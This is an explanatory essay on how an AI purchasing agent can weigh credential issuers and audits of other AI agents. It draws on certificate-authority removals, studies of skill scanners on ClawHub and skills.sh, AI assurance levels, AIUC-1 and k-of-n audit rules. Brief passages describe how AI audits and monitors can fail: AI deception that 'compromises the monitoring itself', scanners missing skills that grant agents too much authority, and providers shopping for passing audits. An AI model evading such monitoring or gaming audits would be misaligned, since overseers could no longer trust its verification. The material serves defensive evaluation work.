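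Chrome enforced its cut-off for Entrust using timestamps from log operators rather than the dates Entrust put on its certificates. Under Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, an authority submits each certificate to a log and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp. Chrome required at least one timestamp from before the cut-off. If Entrust had signed a certificate in December and dated it October, the timestamp would still have been from December. Entrust could have evaded the cut-off only with the help of a dishonest log operator. Browsers could guard against even that by requiring every timestamp on a certificate to be early enough, according to *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025). By 2025, all the major browsers, including Firefox, required logging.

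A client can keep its own record of when it first saw each credential. Suppose an unfamiliar agent arrives on 10 March 2027 with a credential from the translators' association dated 15 December 2026. The purchasing agent has no record of that credential from before the cut-off, so it rejects the newcomer. But it would also reject an honest agent that the association really did test in December. A public log with reliable timestamps would let the client distinguish backdated credentials from genuine ones.

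An age limit on credentials doesn't prevent backdating, but it also helps by limiting how long the client is exposed to it. Ayer argues that Mozilla should have limited the expiry dates of Entrust's certificates instead of their issue dates. Website certificates could last at most 398 days, so any issued by 30 November 2024 would expire by 2 January 2026. If the purchasing agent accepts credentials for only 90 days after their stated signing date, one backdated to 31 December 2026 stops working on 31 March 2027.

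Logs are less useful for claims about AI agents than for website certificates. Google can watch the logs for certificates that name google.com and recognise any it did not request, but nobody can tell from a log entry whether an agent keeps documents confidential. Providers could still use the log to spot credentials for agents they don't run, and anyone could notice that a laboratory which normally tests five agents a month has certified 60 in a week.

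### Copied lists

Many programs copy a whitelist instead of maintaining their own. Ma and colleagues collected 619 snapshots of ten root stores and found that Linux distributions, Android and the programming platform Node.js all derived theirs from Mozilla's. They compared each copy with Mozilla's list over time, counting only versions that changed which roots it accepted for websites. They also recorded when each copy dropped authorities that Mozilla had removed for urgent security reasons, such as Certinomis, which Mozilla removed in July 2019.

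| Copy of Mozilla's list | Average versions behind | Days after Mozilla that it dropped Certinomis |
|---|---|---|
| Alpine Linux | 0.73 | 262 |
| Debian and Ubuntu | 1.96 | 332 |
| Node.js | 2.1 | 109 |
| Android | 3.22 | 430 |
| Amazon Linux | 4.83 | 630 |

The dates come from software releases and are approximate, but an error of a few days can't explain delays this long. Copies were not always slower. Debian and Ubuntu dropped WoSign and StartCom 120 days before Mozilla removed them completely, although Mozilla had already been refusing their new certificates for months.

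Suppose the purchasing agent hires two agents a week because an issuer vouches for them, and the translation council then removes that issuer. If the company's copy of the council's list is 630 days behind, the purchasing agent hires another 180 agents before it drops the issuer. If the company updates its copy every week, the purchasing agent hires about two.

Copies also lost Mozilla's restrictions. Mozilla's file lists what each root may be used for and can include a cut-off date, but most copies were plain collections of certificates that could not record either. As a result, Debian and Ubuntu at various times accepted 19 roots for websites that Mozilla had never accepted for that purpose.

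The same problem complicated Symantec's removal. In 2020 Mozilla put cut-off dates on twelve Symantec roots in the root list that other projects copy. Debian and Ubuntu couldn't represent the dates, so they removed eleven of the roots entirely. This broke so many programs that Debian put them back. Node.js skipped the update, so it kept two unrelated roots that Mozilla had removed in the same version.

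Little had changed by the time Entrust was removed. Ayer surveyed prominent programs that use Mozilla's list and found that the vast majority would handle Entrust's cut-off incorrectly. Most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject old certificates as well as new ones.

A client that imports a list should therefore keep every restriction on each entry. If its software can't apply one, it should hold the entry back and alert a person, who can decide whether to remove the issuer or accept the risk. The client should check for updates daily and stop using a copy more than, say, seven days old to approve new agents. Imports should leave the client's own block list unchanged, so that an update can't restore an issuer the company has removed. Somebody should also follow the publisher's announcements, since some restrictions may never be added to the file. Mozilla put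 some of its own in Firefox's code, where anyone copying only the list would miss them.

### Keeping the list open to newcomers

A whitelist can also fail by excluding good issuers. A website has little reason to use a new certificate authority until it is on the lists of all the browsers and other programs the website wants to support, including old versions that no longer receive updates. An early draft on "trust anchor identifiers" from the IETF, which sets the internet's technical standards, describes this problem for new authorities and for existing ones with new keys. It proposes that the client indicate to the website which authorities it accepts, so that the website can choose a suitable certificate. The trusted_authorities field in credential requests does something similar for agents, but a new issuer still needs at least some clients to list it.

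A few list owners can have great power over this market. Ma and colleagues traced at least 77% of the 200 most common client programs on a large network to the lists of Mozilla, Apple or Microsoft. An authority that all three reject can hardly sell website certificates. If most clients import one council's list, an auditor of AI agents that the council rejects could have the same trouble selling audits.

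Excluding new issuers also makes the existing ones harder to remove. Browsers dropped DigiNotar within days, but gave Symantec's many customers over a year to switch. If one laboratory certifies 27 of a company's 30 approved agents, the laboratory knows that removing it would stop nearly all the agents' work. The company might then tolerate misconduct that it would not accept from a smaller issuer.

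The argument for a closed list is that each additional issuer could let in a false claim. Suppose each issuer has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, independent of the others. With *n* issuers, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 4% for four issuers, 71% for 122 and 92% for 247. Ma and colleagues counted an average of 122 roots in Mozilla's list and 247 in Microsoft's. The 1% is invented, and one authority may own several roots, but risk grows with the length of the list.

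Microsoft's longer list also included weaker authorities. Of the 30 roots that only Microsoft accepted, 11 had failed to get onto Mozilla's list because they were rejected or withdrawn. Most people may not need such long lists. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which 90% of roots went unused, though it covered only 22 users.

The case for an open list is that a closed one protects incumbents, and the company may know too little to choose issuers well. For example, a small association in Osaka may judge legal Japanese better than any large testing firm. But when issuers compete, agent providers may prefer the most lenient one, because they usually pay for their own audits.

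A short list with an open application process is probably best for the purchasing agent. Any issuer may apply under published criteria, and the company tries to keep at least two unrelated issuers for each type of claim. The company should look for another issuer whenever one supports more than half of its approved agents. The exact share matters less than acting before removing an issuer becomes too disruptive.

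### A procedure for the purchasing agent

The company can admit an issuer in four steps:

1. Confirm the issuer's key through a second channel, such as a phone call to a number found independently, and ask who owns the issuer. WoSign's secret purchase of StartCom shows why ownership matters.
2. Read how the issuer tests each type of claim. Require it to report breaches and false credentials within 72 hours and to announce any change of owner.
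3. Retest 20 randomly chosen agents that it has approved. If 10% of its approvals are wrong and the retest catches every error, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If 2% are wrong, the chance is only 33%.
4. Accept the issuer for one type of claim and for low-value work for six months, then review its entry before widening it.

The retest is expensive, and a company that can't afford it could share the work with other companies or lengthen the trial period. If a new issuer has fewer than 20 approvals, the company could retest all of them. Requiring a long history instead would exclude every new issuer.

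Removal needs triggers that the company sets in advance, because an important supplier will always have reasons for a delay.

| Trigger | What the company does | Closest browser case |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key or breach of unknown extent | Removes the issuer the same day and blocks its key | DigiNotar |
| Backdating or lying to clients | Removes it, or sets a cut-off based on someone else's timestamps | WoSign |
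| Repeated errors or broken promises | Sets a cut-off date and tells affected providers | Entrust |
| Contained error, promptly reported | Blocks only the false credentials | Comodo |
| Undisclosed change of owner | Accepts no new credentials until it has reviewed the issuer | StartCom |
| End date on the entry | Lets the entry lapse unless someone renews it | Mozilla's age limit for roots |

The age limit in the last row applies even to authorities that have done nothing wrong. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Firefox stops accepting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old.

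The company should penalize an issuer less for a mistake it reports than for one it conceals. If the company removed every issuer that reported a mistake, issuers would stop reporting them. It should still record each incident, because the record also affects the issuer's reputation.

One named person should have the authority to remove an issuer without a meeting, and a second person should review the decision within a few days. After a removal, the company should list the agents that relied on the issuer and stop giving confidential work to those with no other acceptable evidence. It should rehearse these steps before an issuer fails. Google built a similar test into Chrome so that website operators could simulate a cut-off before it took effect.

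A removed issuer can apply again. For Entrust, Mozilla wanted a candid account of the failures and their causes, a credible plan to fix them and commitments that outsiders could measure. Mozilla proposed that WoSign complete a list of tasks, reapply no earlier than 1 June 2017 and return only with new roots. The purchasing agent's company could likewise require a new key and another six-month trial. The old key stays on the block list, so credentials signed with it remain invalid even after the issuer returns.

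## Checking that several audits cover the same claim

A rule that requires two audits of a claim works only if both audits test the same property of the same thing. If one laboratory finds that an agent translates accurately and another finds no malware in its files, the client has only one audit of each claim and should reject both claims under the rule.

### A matching test

Before it adds two audits together, the client should compare them on five points:

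1. **Version.** Both reports identify the agent by the same hash, a short code computed from its files that changes whenever any file changes. A version number is weaker, because the provider can edit the agent and keep the number.
2. **Claim.** Both auditors tested the same statement, worded so that a test could prove it wrong. "Text from one customer never appears in a reply to another" qualifies, but "secure" does not.
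3. **Scope and method.** Both auditors examined the parts of the agent that the client will use, with methods that could have caught the same fault. The methods need not be identical.
4. **Date.** Both examinations fall within the client's age limit. The date of the testing matters here, since an issuer can sign an old result today.
5. **Result.** Both reports give the number of tests, the number of failures and the pass mark. A badge gives none of these.

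The purchasing agent had no evidence that the Osaka firm's translation agent keeps documents confidential. Suppose the purchasing agent's company now requires two audits of that claim, and by 15 December 2026 it has five documents, all from issuers it accepts for security claims. The hash of the translation agent's current version begins with 7c41.

| Document | Version | What the issuer examined | Date of testing | Result | Counts? |
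|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security laboratory's report | 7c41 | Leaks between customers, with 500 hostile prompts | 4 December | No leaks | Yes |
| Company test team's report | 7c41 | Leaks between customers, with 300 hostile prompts | 9 December | No leaks | Yes |
| Malware scan | 7c41 | Known malware in the agent's files | 10 December | Clean | No, different claim |
| Second laboratory's report | 19be | Leaks between customers, with 800 hostile prompts | 2 September | No leaks | No, older version |
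| Certification badge | Not given | Not given | Not given | "Certified" | No, unreadable |

A client that counted signatures would find five audits here, but only two match the claim. The malware scan is recent, readable and about the right version, but the agent would have passed it even if it leaked every contract it received. Passing an audit is evidence for a claim only if the audit could have failed the agent had the claim been false.

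The scan is still useful as the company's only audit of a separate claim, that the files contain no known malware. The client should therefore count audits for each claim rather than for each agent.

### Three scanners and 67,453 skills

The best measurements of how far audits overlap come from agent skills. A skill is an installable bundle of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular task. Because a skill is a set of files, several automated scanners can easily examine the same one. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, as it stood on 31 May 2026.

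Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the whole collection. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. Much of this low overlap comes from differences in what the scanners inspect.

| Scanner | What it inspects | What it can miss | Share of all skills flagged |
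|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | Instructions that give an agent too much authority | 7.75% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords and dangerous commands | Whether a command suits the skill's purpose | 6.57% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | Known malware and bundled code it does not see | 48.71% |

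None of the three fully observes what an agent does when it runs the skill.

ClawHub also gives each skill an overall verdict. Of the 206 skills judged "malicious", VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. Of the 25,504 judged "suspicious", SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal flagged 12.7%. This difference makes sense if malware is usually in a skill's bundled code and excessive authority is usually in its instructions. But a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, assigned the verdicts after receiving the scanners' results, so these figures can't establish which scanner was right.

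One skill in the collection copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login session already open on the computer. It has a SkillSpector risk score of 100 and an overall verdict of "clean". Both can be correct, since the skill's access is sensitive but openly declared. If a client recorded them as a fail and a pass on "safety", they would wrongly appear to contradict each other.

Koc and colleagues counted missing, outdated and failed scans as not flagged. This has little effect on the overlap figures, since VirusTotal, for example, lacked a usable result for only 1,813 skills. But a client that used the same rule to decide about a single skill would treat a missing audit as a pass.

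### Four reports on a voice-message skill

Even reports about the same line of code can be hard to match. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compared public reports from four scanners on 386 skills. One of these skills, voice-message, instructs an agent to generate audio and then run a script that contacts the messaging service Feishu/Lark. The command includes an access token, which works much like a password.

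Snyk's scanner reported a high-severity problem with the handling of credentials and blocked the skill. SkillSpector reported that the skill lacked warnings for users, rated this medium severity and passed the skill. Socket and Agent Trust Hub also passed it, and neither report contained a finding about the token.

The skill passes by a majority vote of three to one. But if the client wants to know whether the skill handles credentials safely, only Snyk's report clearly covers that, and Snyk found the handling unsafe. SkillSpector's finding is about what the user is told. The other two scanners may have examined the token and found it acceptable, or they may have no rule for it, and a pass alone doesn't show which.

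To compare all 386 skills, Gao and colleagues translated each scanner's categories into a common list of mechanisms, or ways a threat operates, such as running code or tampering with dependencies. They counted each mechanism once per skill. Of the 773 combinations of skill and mechanism, 618 (79.9%) appeared in only one scanner's reports. Agent Trust Hub reported 418 of these.

Some of those findings may be the same finding under two names. In a separate comparison of skills known to be malicious, two scanners flagged the same command, which downloads a script and runs it. Cisco's scanner filed it under "Supply Chain Attack", while Caterpillar filed it under "Data Exfiltration" and described it as remote code execution. The common list assigned the two reports different mechanisms, so the command counted as two findings, each unconfirmed by any other scanner.

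Audits can also use the same name for different checks. Caterpillar's "Data exfiltration" category covers sending data out with either of two common command-line tools. SkillSpector's category of the same name also includes collecting secrets and looking through sensitive folders. A skill that only collects secrets could therefore pass Caterpillar's check and fail SkillSpector's. To tell whether two audits cover the same claim, the client has to compare their definitions and evidence, preferably down to the line of code.

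The versions may not match either. The SkillSpector reports came from ClawHub and the other three from another marketplace, skills.sh. Gao and colleagues paired the skills by text similarity rather than by hash. They required 80% overlap between the words in the first 200 characters and 50% overlap between 20-character sequences across the whole document. Two versions that differ by one dangerous command could easily meet both requirements, so the scanners may disagree in some cases because they examined different files.

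### Different questions, different strictness or error

When two audits disagree, the auditors may have asked different questions, set different pass marks or made a mistake. Each cause calls for a different response, and the ClawHub figures show how much differences in questions and pass marks can matter.

VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434, so they could have agreed on up to 85% of the skills that either one flagged. They both flagged only 586 skills, or 6.5%, and chance alone would have produced about 343. A difference in strictness can't explain so small an overlap, because the scanners flag skills at nearly the same rate. They were most likely checking for different things, although error may also contribute.

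SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, more than seven times as many as static analysis. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did, only 13.5% of the skills flagged by either scanner would have been flagged by both. The actual figure of 10.4% is fairly close to that maximum, and SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of skills overall. The low overlap is therefore weaker evidence of conflict between the two scanners than it seems. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. Its flags are advisories about risk, which a skill can receive without doing anything wrong, so it has a lower threshold and also checks for something different.

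*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that flag rates on skills.sh also varied, from 3.8% to 27.3% across five scanners. In a common set of 27,111 skills, at least one scanner flagged 8,402. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

If the audit reports include counts, the client can correct for differences in the auditors' strictness. Suppose the security laboratory allows one leak in 500 prompts and the company's test team allows none. The Osaka agent leaks once in each test, so the laboratory passes it and the test team fails it. The purchasing agent can ignore both verdicts and apply its own limit to the reported counts. If the reports gave only a pass and a fail, it couldn't tell that the auditors had seen nearly the same behaviour.

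If two audits disagree despite using the same question, version and pass mark, the remaining explanation is error, some of which is chance. Suppose an agent translates 95% of legal sentences correctly, and two auditors each test it on 200 randomly chosen sentences with a pass mark of 95%. The agent has about a 58% chance of passing each test, so the auditors will reach opposite verdicts about 49% of the time, even if neither does anything wrong. A client who saw the scores, such as 190 and 188 out of 200, could tell how little the results differ.

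Audits can agree and still be wrong. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and used a language model to compare each skill with excerpts from its surrounding code project. Only 15 still looked suspicious. Measuring the scanners' error properly requires a more reliable reference, such as human experts' judgements of the same skills.

The purchasing agent should work through the explanations starting with the quickest to check. Comparing the hashes and the wording of the claims takes seconds, and applying one pass mark to both sets of counts takes little longer. If the audits still disagree, the company can ask both auditors to repeat the disputed test on the same version. In the meantime, the company should not give the agent confidential work, because a demonstrated leak is a reason to refuse the agent even if many other audits found none.

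### From skills to whole agents

The percentages from skill scanners don't apply to audits of whole agents, which may take months and involve interviews as well as tests. The five points of the matching test still apply, but an agent's version is much harder to establish because an agent is usually a service on the provider's computers, whereas a skill is a set of files that anyone can hash.

An agent's behaviour can change while its underlying model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable AI, lists many settings that can cause this, including the system prompt, tools, memory, filters and the sources from which the agent retrieves information. Enabling even one new tool can make an earlier finding misleading, so a hash of the model alone is too narrow to show that two audits examined the same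 agent.

The Osaka firm could list all these settings in one file and give both auditors its hash. Matching hashes would show that the auditors had worked from the same list, but someone would still have to check that the firm's live service follows it. Skills have a smaller version of this problem, since a skill that downloads a script each time it runs can keep the same hash while the script changes.

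Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how deeply an auditor has looked.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The system from outside, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Some of the system's internals, test logs, incident records and staff | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
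| 3 | Several years | All models, processes and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Also the hardware, with surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to become achievable by the middle of the year, and regarded the top two levels as not yet feasible. Level 2 auditors check that the model they tested is the one in use, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two. Level 1 auditors largely take the company's word for such things. If a level 1 and a level 2 audit both report no serious problems, the level 2 audit ties its result to the live service, but the level 1 audit may not.

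These levels are meant for companies like the one that built the language model inside the Osaka agent. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which a small translation firm is unlikely to pay. The firm also cannot use the model developer's audit as evidence of its own confidentiality, because it has added its own prompts, tools and document storage, and safe components can form an unsafe system.

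Their proposal also suggests different age limits for different claims. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review major changes when they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Findings would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. The purchasing agent could apply this by accepting a report on staff access to documents for 180 days but discarding a leak test as soon as the settings file changes.

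A certification called AIUC-1 is closer to what the Osaka firm might obtain. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, an accredited auditor. The parties first decide which agents to assess. AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards, helps close them, and tests the agents for faults such as data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, the tests use thousands of adversarial prompts, and the auditor's review includes the agents' code, configuration, and logs.

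The client should count the certificate as one audit, even though two organisations contribute to it. AIUC tests how the agent behaves, while the auditor examines documents and records, so the auditor's review is not a second test for leaks.

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and lets the vendor choose which agent, tools and data flows fall within the certificate's scope. If the Osaka firm also runs a customer-service chatbot, its certificate might cover only the chatbot. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the exact agent, model versions, tools and data flows a certificate covers, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

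The methods behind a certificate can vary from one requirement to the next. Sigman lists third-party testing under safety, but Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. A client that wants two tests of harmful output therefore needs the full report for each certificate to see whether anyone ran such a test. The requirements may also differ between two certificates of the same name issued a year apart, since AIUC describes the standard as "refreshed quarterly", according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

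Zeltser suggests that buyers also ask for ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 assesses a particular agent and ISO 42001 assesses the management around it, so they complement each other but don't count as two audits of the same claim. If the Osaka firm held both, the purchasing agent would have at most one audit of whether the translation agent leaks contracts, and none if AIUC hadn't tested that agent.

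## Setting how many audits must agree

The Osaka firm's translation agent has passed two audits of the claim that it keeps documents confidential. Both covered the current version, and the purchasing agent accepts both issuers. But either auditor could be wrong, and the firm could have commissioned other audits and withheld them.

A *k*-of-*n* rule accepts a claim if at least *k* of *n* audits support it. The rule can make two errors: accepting a bad agent, meaning one for which the claim is false, and rejecting a good one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out both errors for committees that vote on business projects, and their formula applies equally to auditors. If each auditor passes an agent with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of *n* pass it is

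*h*(*k*, *n*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* auditors from *n*. Suppose each auditor passes 10% of bad agents (its miss rate) and fails 5% of good ones (its false-alarm rate).

| Rule | Bad agents accepted | Good agents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 19% | 0.25% |
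| 2 of 2 | 1% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |

For a fixed number of audits, raising *k* keeps out more bad agents but also more good ones. Adding audits can reduce both errors, and requiring 2 of 3 to agree produces fewer of each than relying on a single audit. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) reports the same improvement for majority votes among three medical tests that were each right 80%, 90% or 95% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz note that if evaluation cost nothing, a committee could easily reach perfect decisions.

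This depends on every auditor actually checking the agents. If one of three auditors passes every agent, a 2-of-3 rule needs only one pass from the other two, so it accepts 19% of bad agents instead of 2.8%.

### Several keys, one judgment

People also use "2 of 3" to describe a threshold signature, in which three people or machines each hold a share of one private key and any two of them can sign together. The client sees one ordinary signature and usually can't tell which two took part. This makes the key harder to steal, because a thief needs two shares. But if a laboratory splits its key among three directors and two of them sign a test report, the client should still count it as one audit, because there has been only one test.

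Web certificates do the opposite, with one signature based on several checks. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, but an attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority can fool that check. The CA/Browser Forum (2024), in which browser makers and certificate authorities set common rules, therefore held a ballot on repeating the check from several places on the network.

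According to *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, the rule allows one dissent among two to five remote checks and two among six or more. Bonjean (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, gives the minimum as three remote checks from 15 March 2026. The agreeing checks must also span at least two of the regions that internet address registries serve, which makes it harder for one attacker to fool them all. The certificate authority SwissSign lists increases to four checks in June 2026 and five in December.

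With five remote checks, four must agree. With six, four are still enough, so the sixth check makes the rule more lenient. If an attacker has a 20% chance of fooling each remote check, independently, the chance of fooling at least four rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. Sah and Stiglitz prove that if the number of required approvals stays fixed, each extra evaluator makes acceptance more likely, for good and bad candidates alike.

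### When two auditors miss the same fault

The table above assumes that auditors err independently. Auditors who share tools or test data may make the same mistakes, which would change the error rates of a 2-of-2 rule.

Let two auditors each miss a bad agent with probability *q*, and score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss, minus *q*², which is what that chance would be under independence. Each score has variance *q*(1 − *q*). The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by this variance, so

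P(both miss) = *q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*).

For two auditors with different miss rates, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the equivalent probability that both miss a problem as the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between their misses.

With *q* = 10%, both auditors miss 1% of bad agents at *r* = 0, 3.7% at *r* = 0.3 and 5.5% at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1 they miss 10%, and the second audit adds nothing. So a modest correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of bad agents that get through. If false alarms are equally correlated, it also slightly reduces the share of good agents rejected, from 9.75% to 8.3%, because the auditors more often reject the same ones.

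*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test caught nine of the ten cancers. Two independent tests that each catch 90% of cancers would together catch 99%, but the repeat test also missed the patient the first had missed. It added 48 false alarms to the first test's 129. The correlation between the two results among the cancer patients was 0.67, although ten cancers are far too few to measure it well.

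A client that doesn't know *r* can still put an upper bound on how often two auditors both miss a bad agent. Böttcher and colleagues use inequalities that hold for any kind of dependence, and these imply that the two can't both miss more often than the better one misses alone. Requiring a second pass therefore never lets in more bad agents. In the worst case, it doesn't keep any more of them out, and the client has paid for an extra audit and perhaps turned away some good agents.

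### Three scanners against human judgment

Testing a *k*-of-*n* rule on real audits requires knowing which agents are actually bad. Xiong and Zhang (2026) established this for the skills on ClawHub in *After the Party*. ClawHub is the registry that Koc and colleagues studied, where three scanners examine each skill and seldom flag the same ones.

They kept only skills that had a usable result from all three scanners and whose current version exactly matched an archived copy. Of the 276 that remained, at least one scanner had flagged 122 and none had flagged 154. Two experienced reviewers then labelled 180 of them, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, without seeing the scanners' results, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The reviewers decided that 69 deserved a flag, meaning that the skill raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a broader standard than malice.

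Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Flag-worthy skills it flagged | Good skills it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Based on a language model | 61.06% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% |

The three scanners' miss rates for flag-worthy skills are 38.94%, 78.33% and 74.89%. The performance of scanner combinations isn't reported, but if the scanners' errors were independent, about 23% of flag-worthy skills (the product of the three rates) would get past all three.

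The actual share of flag-worthy skills that got three clean results depends on how many flag-worthy skills were in the pool. The published rates are consistent with about 107. No scanner flagged 154 skills, and 24.16% of those, or about 37, deserved a flag. So all three scanners missed roughly 37 of the 107 flag-worthy skills, or 35%. If the scanners erred independently, about 18% of skills with three clean results would deserve a flag, compared with the measured 24.16%.

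The next table compares three rules a client might use. The first row follows directly from the published rates. The figures in the other rows are calculated from Xiong and Zhang's data, and they do not report them.

| Accept a skill if | Flag-worthy skills accepted | The same, if errors were independent | Good skills rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language-model scanner passes it | 39% | 39% | 19% |
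| All three scanners pass it | 35% | 23% | 31% |
| At least two scanners pass it | 57–79% | 73% | 4–8% |

Adding the two weaker scanners and requiring three clean results is a poor tradeoff. Compared with using the language-model scanner alone, it stops about four or five more flag-worthy skills but rejects about 20 more good ones. If the scanners' errors were independent, it would stop about 17 more flag-worthy skills.

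The 2-of-3 rule does even worse at keeping out flag-worthy skills. It accepts between 57% and 79% of them, while the best scanner alone accepts 39%. The 2-of-3 figure is a range because the published data don't give every combination of results. Static analysis and VirusTotal each miss about three-quarters of flag-worthy skills, and when both miss one, the rule accepts it even if the best scanner flags it. The rule's one advantage is that it rejects few good skills. Gao and colleagues describe how the marketplace skills.sh also displays three scanners' reports for a skill, and a client could easily take a majority vote there without knowing how good each scanner is.

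The scanners check for different things, so some of these misses are not really mistakes, and the three results would fail the matching test for audits of one claim. ClawHub's scanners are therefore an extreme case, and two laboratories running the same kind of leak test should agree more often.

The 24.16% figure is also based on only 100 labelled skills. If they represent a wider population, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way, so the gap between 18% and 24% could be chance. The pool is less than half a percent of the 61,990 skills with results from all three scanners, and it excludes any skill that had changed since the archive's last copy in March 2026. The case against the 2-of-3 rule is stronger than the case for correlated errors, because it follows from the weaker scanners' low detection rates. Xiong and Zhang's 95% intervals for those rates reach only 27% and 31%.

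### Audit shopping

So far, we have assumed that the client sees every audit. In practice, a provider usually commissions and pays for its own audits, and it can show the passes and hide the failures. Raskar and colleagues' two-audit threshold sets *k* at 2 but does not specify *n*.

Suppose a bad agent passes each audit with probability 20%, independently. After *m* audits, the chance that it has passed at least two is 1 − 0.8^*m* − *m* · 0.2 · 0.8^(*m* − 1).

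| Audits commissioned | Chance of at least two passes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 93% |

If the provider has commissioned ten audits, a client that believes it is applying a 2-of-2 rule with a 4% error rate is really applying a 2-of-10 rule.

A provider may not even need ten different auditors, because the same scanner can give a different verdict when rerun. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran several scanners three times on the same skills with the same settings in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. On a set of 129 skills from public registries, the verdict of AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that ClawHub uses, changed between runs for 64.3% of the skills. SkillSpector's verdict changed for 57.4%, and that of Cisco's scanner for 16.3%. Results were steadier on most of the other sets, which were largely made up of artificial skills. Each scanner's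 overall accuracy barely changed from run to run, so a published accuracy score would not reveal these inconsistent verdicts.

Those repeat runs used Qwen3.6, an open model. Yang and colleagues put the cost of one AI-Infra-Guard scan with that model at about half a cent, so a provider could resubmit a skill 20 times for less than ten cents. An auditor whose verdicts vary this much should run the test several times itself and publish every result.

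The client has three remedies for audit shopping, and they work best together.

The purchasing agent can pick two auditors from its whitelist after the provider applies, and count only their verdicts. Even if a bad agent has passed 50 other audits, the chance of accepting it is still 4%. But the named auditors have to report their first result, or the provider can keep retaking the same audit. Honest providers may also need new audits for each new client, because each may name different auditors. Several clients could share the same audits by letting one body, such as a translation council, assign the auditors for all of them.

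**Auditors register every audit before it starts.** The entry gives the agent's hash, the auditor, the claim, the pass mark and the date the result is due. Medical journals require something similar for clinical trials, partly so that sponsors can't hide unfavourable ones. The company can make registration a condition of joining its whitelist, and should treat a result that never appears as a failure. The register needs timestamps from someone other than the auditor, for the same reason credentials do. An auditor outside the whitelist can still test an agent in secret, but the client won't count its pass. However, the provider could use such tests as practice and fix only the faults it expects the registered auditors to look for.

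A client that can see an agent's failed audits has to decide how much they count against it. Rejecting an agent for any failure would be harsh on agents that many clients have had audited. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a good agent that goes through ten audits has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

A fairer rule uses the error rates. If a bad agent passes 20% of audits and a good one passes 95%, a failure is 16 times as likely to come from a bad agent (80% against 5%), and a pass is 4.75 times as likely to come from a good one (95% against 20%). Two passes therefore outweigh one failure, because 4.75² is about 23. The client could then require two passes, plus two more for every failure. Under that rule, a bad agent would have only about a 4.3% chance of ever qualifying, even if it commissioned registered audits indefinitely. A good agent that failed once would qualify once it had four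 passes.

Requiring a set number of audits to agree works for verdicts that can be wrong in either direction, such as a score for translation accuracy. A leak that anyone can reproduce is real, so no number of passes from other audits can outweigh it.

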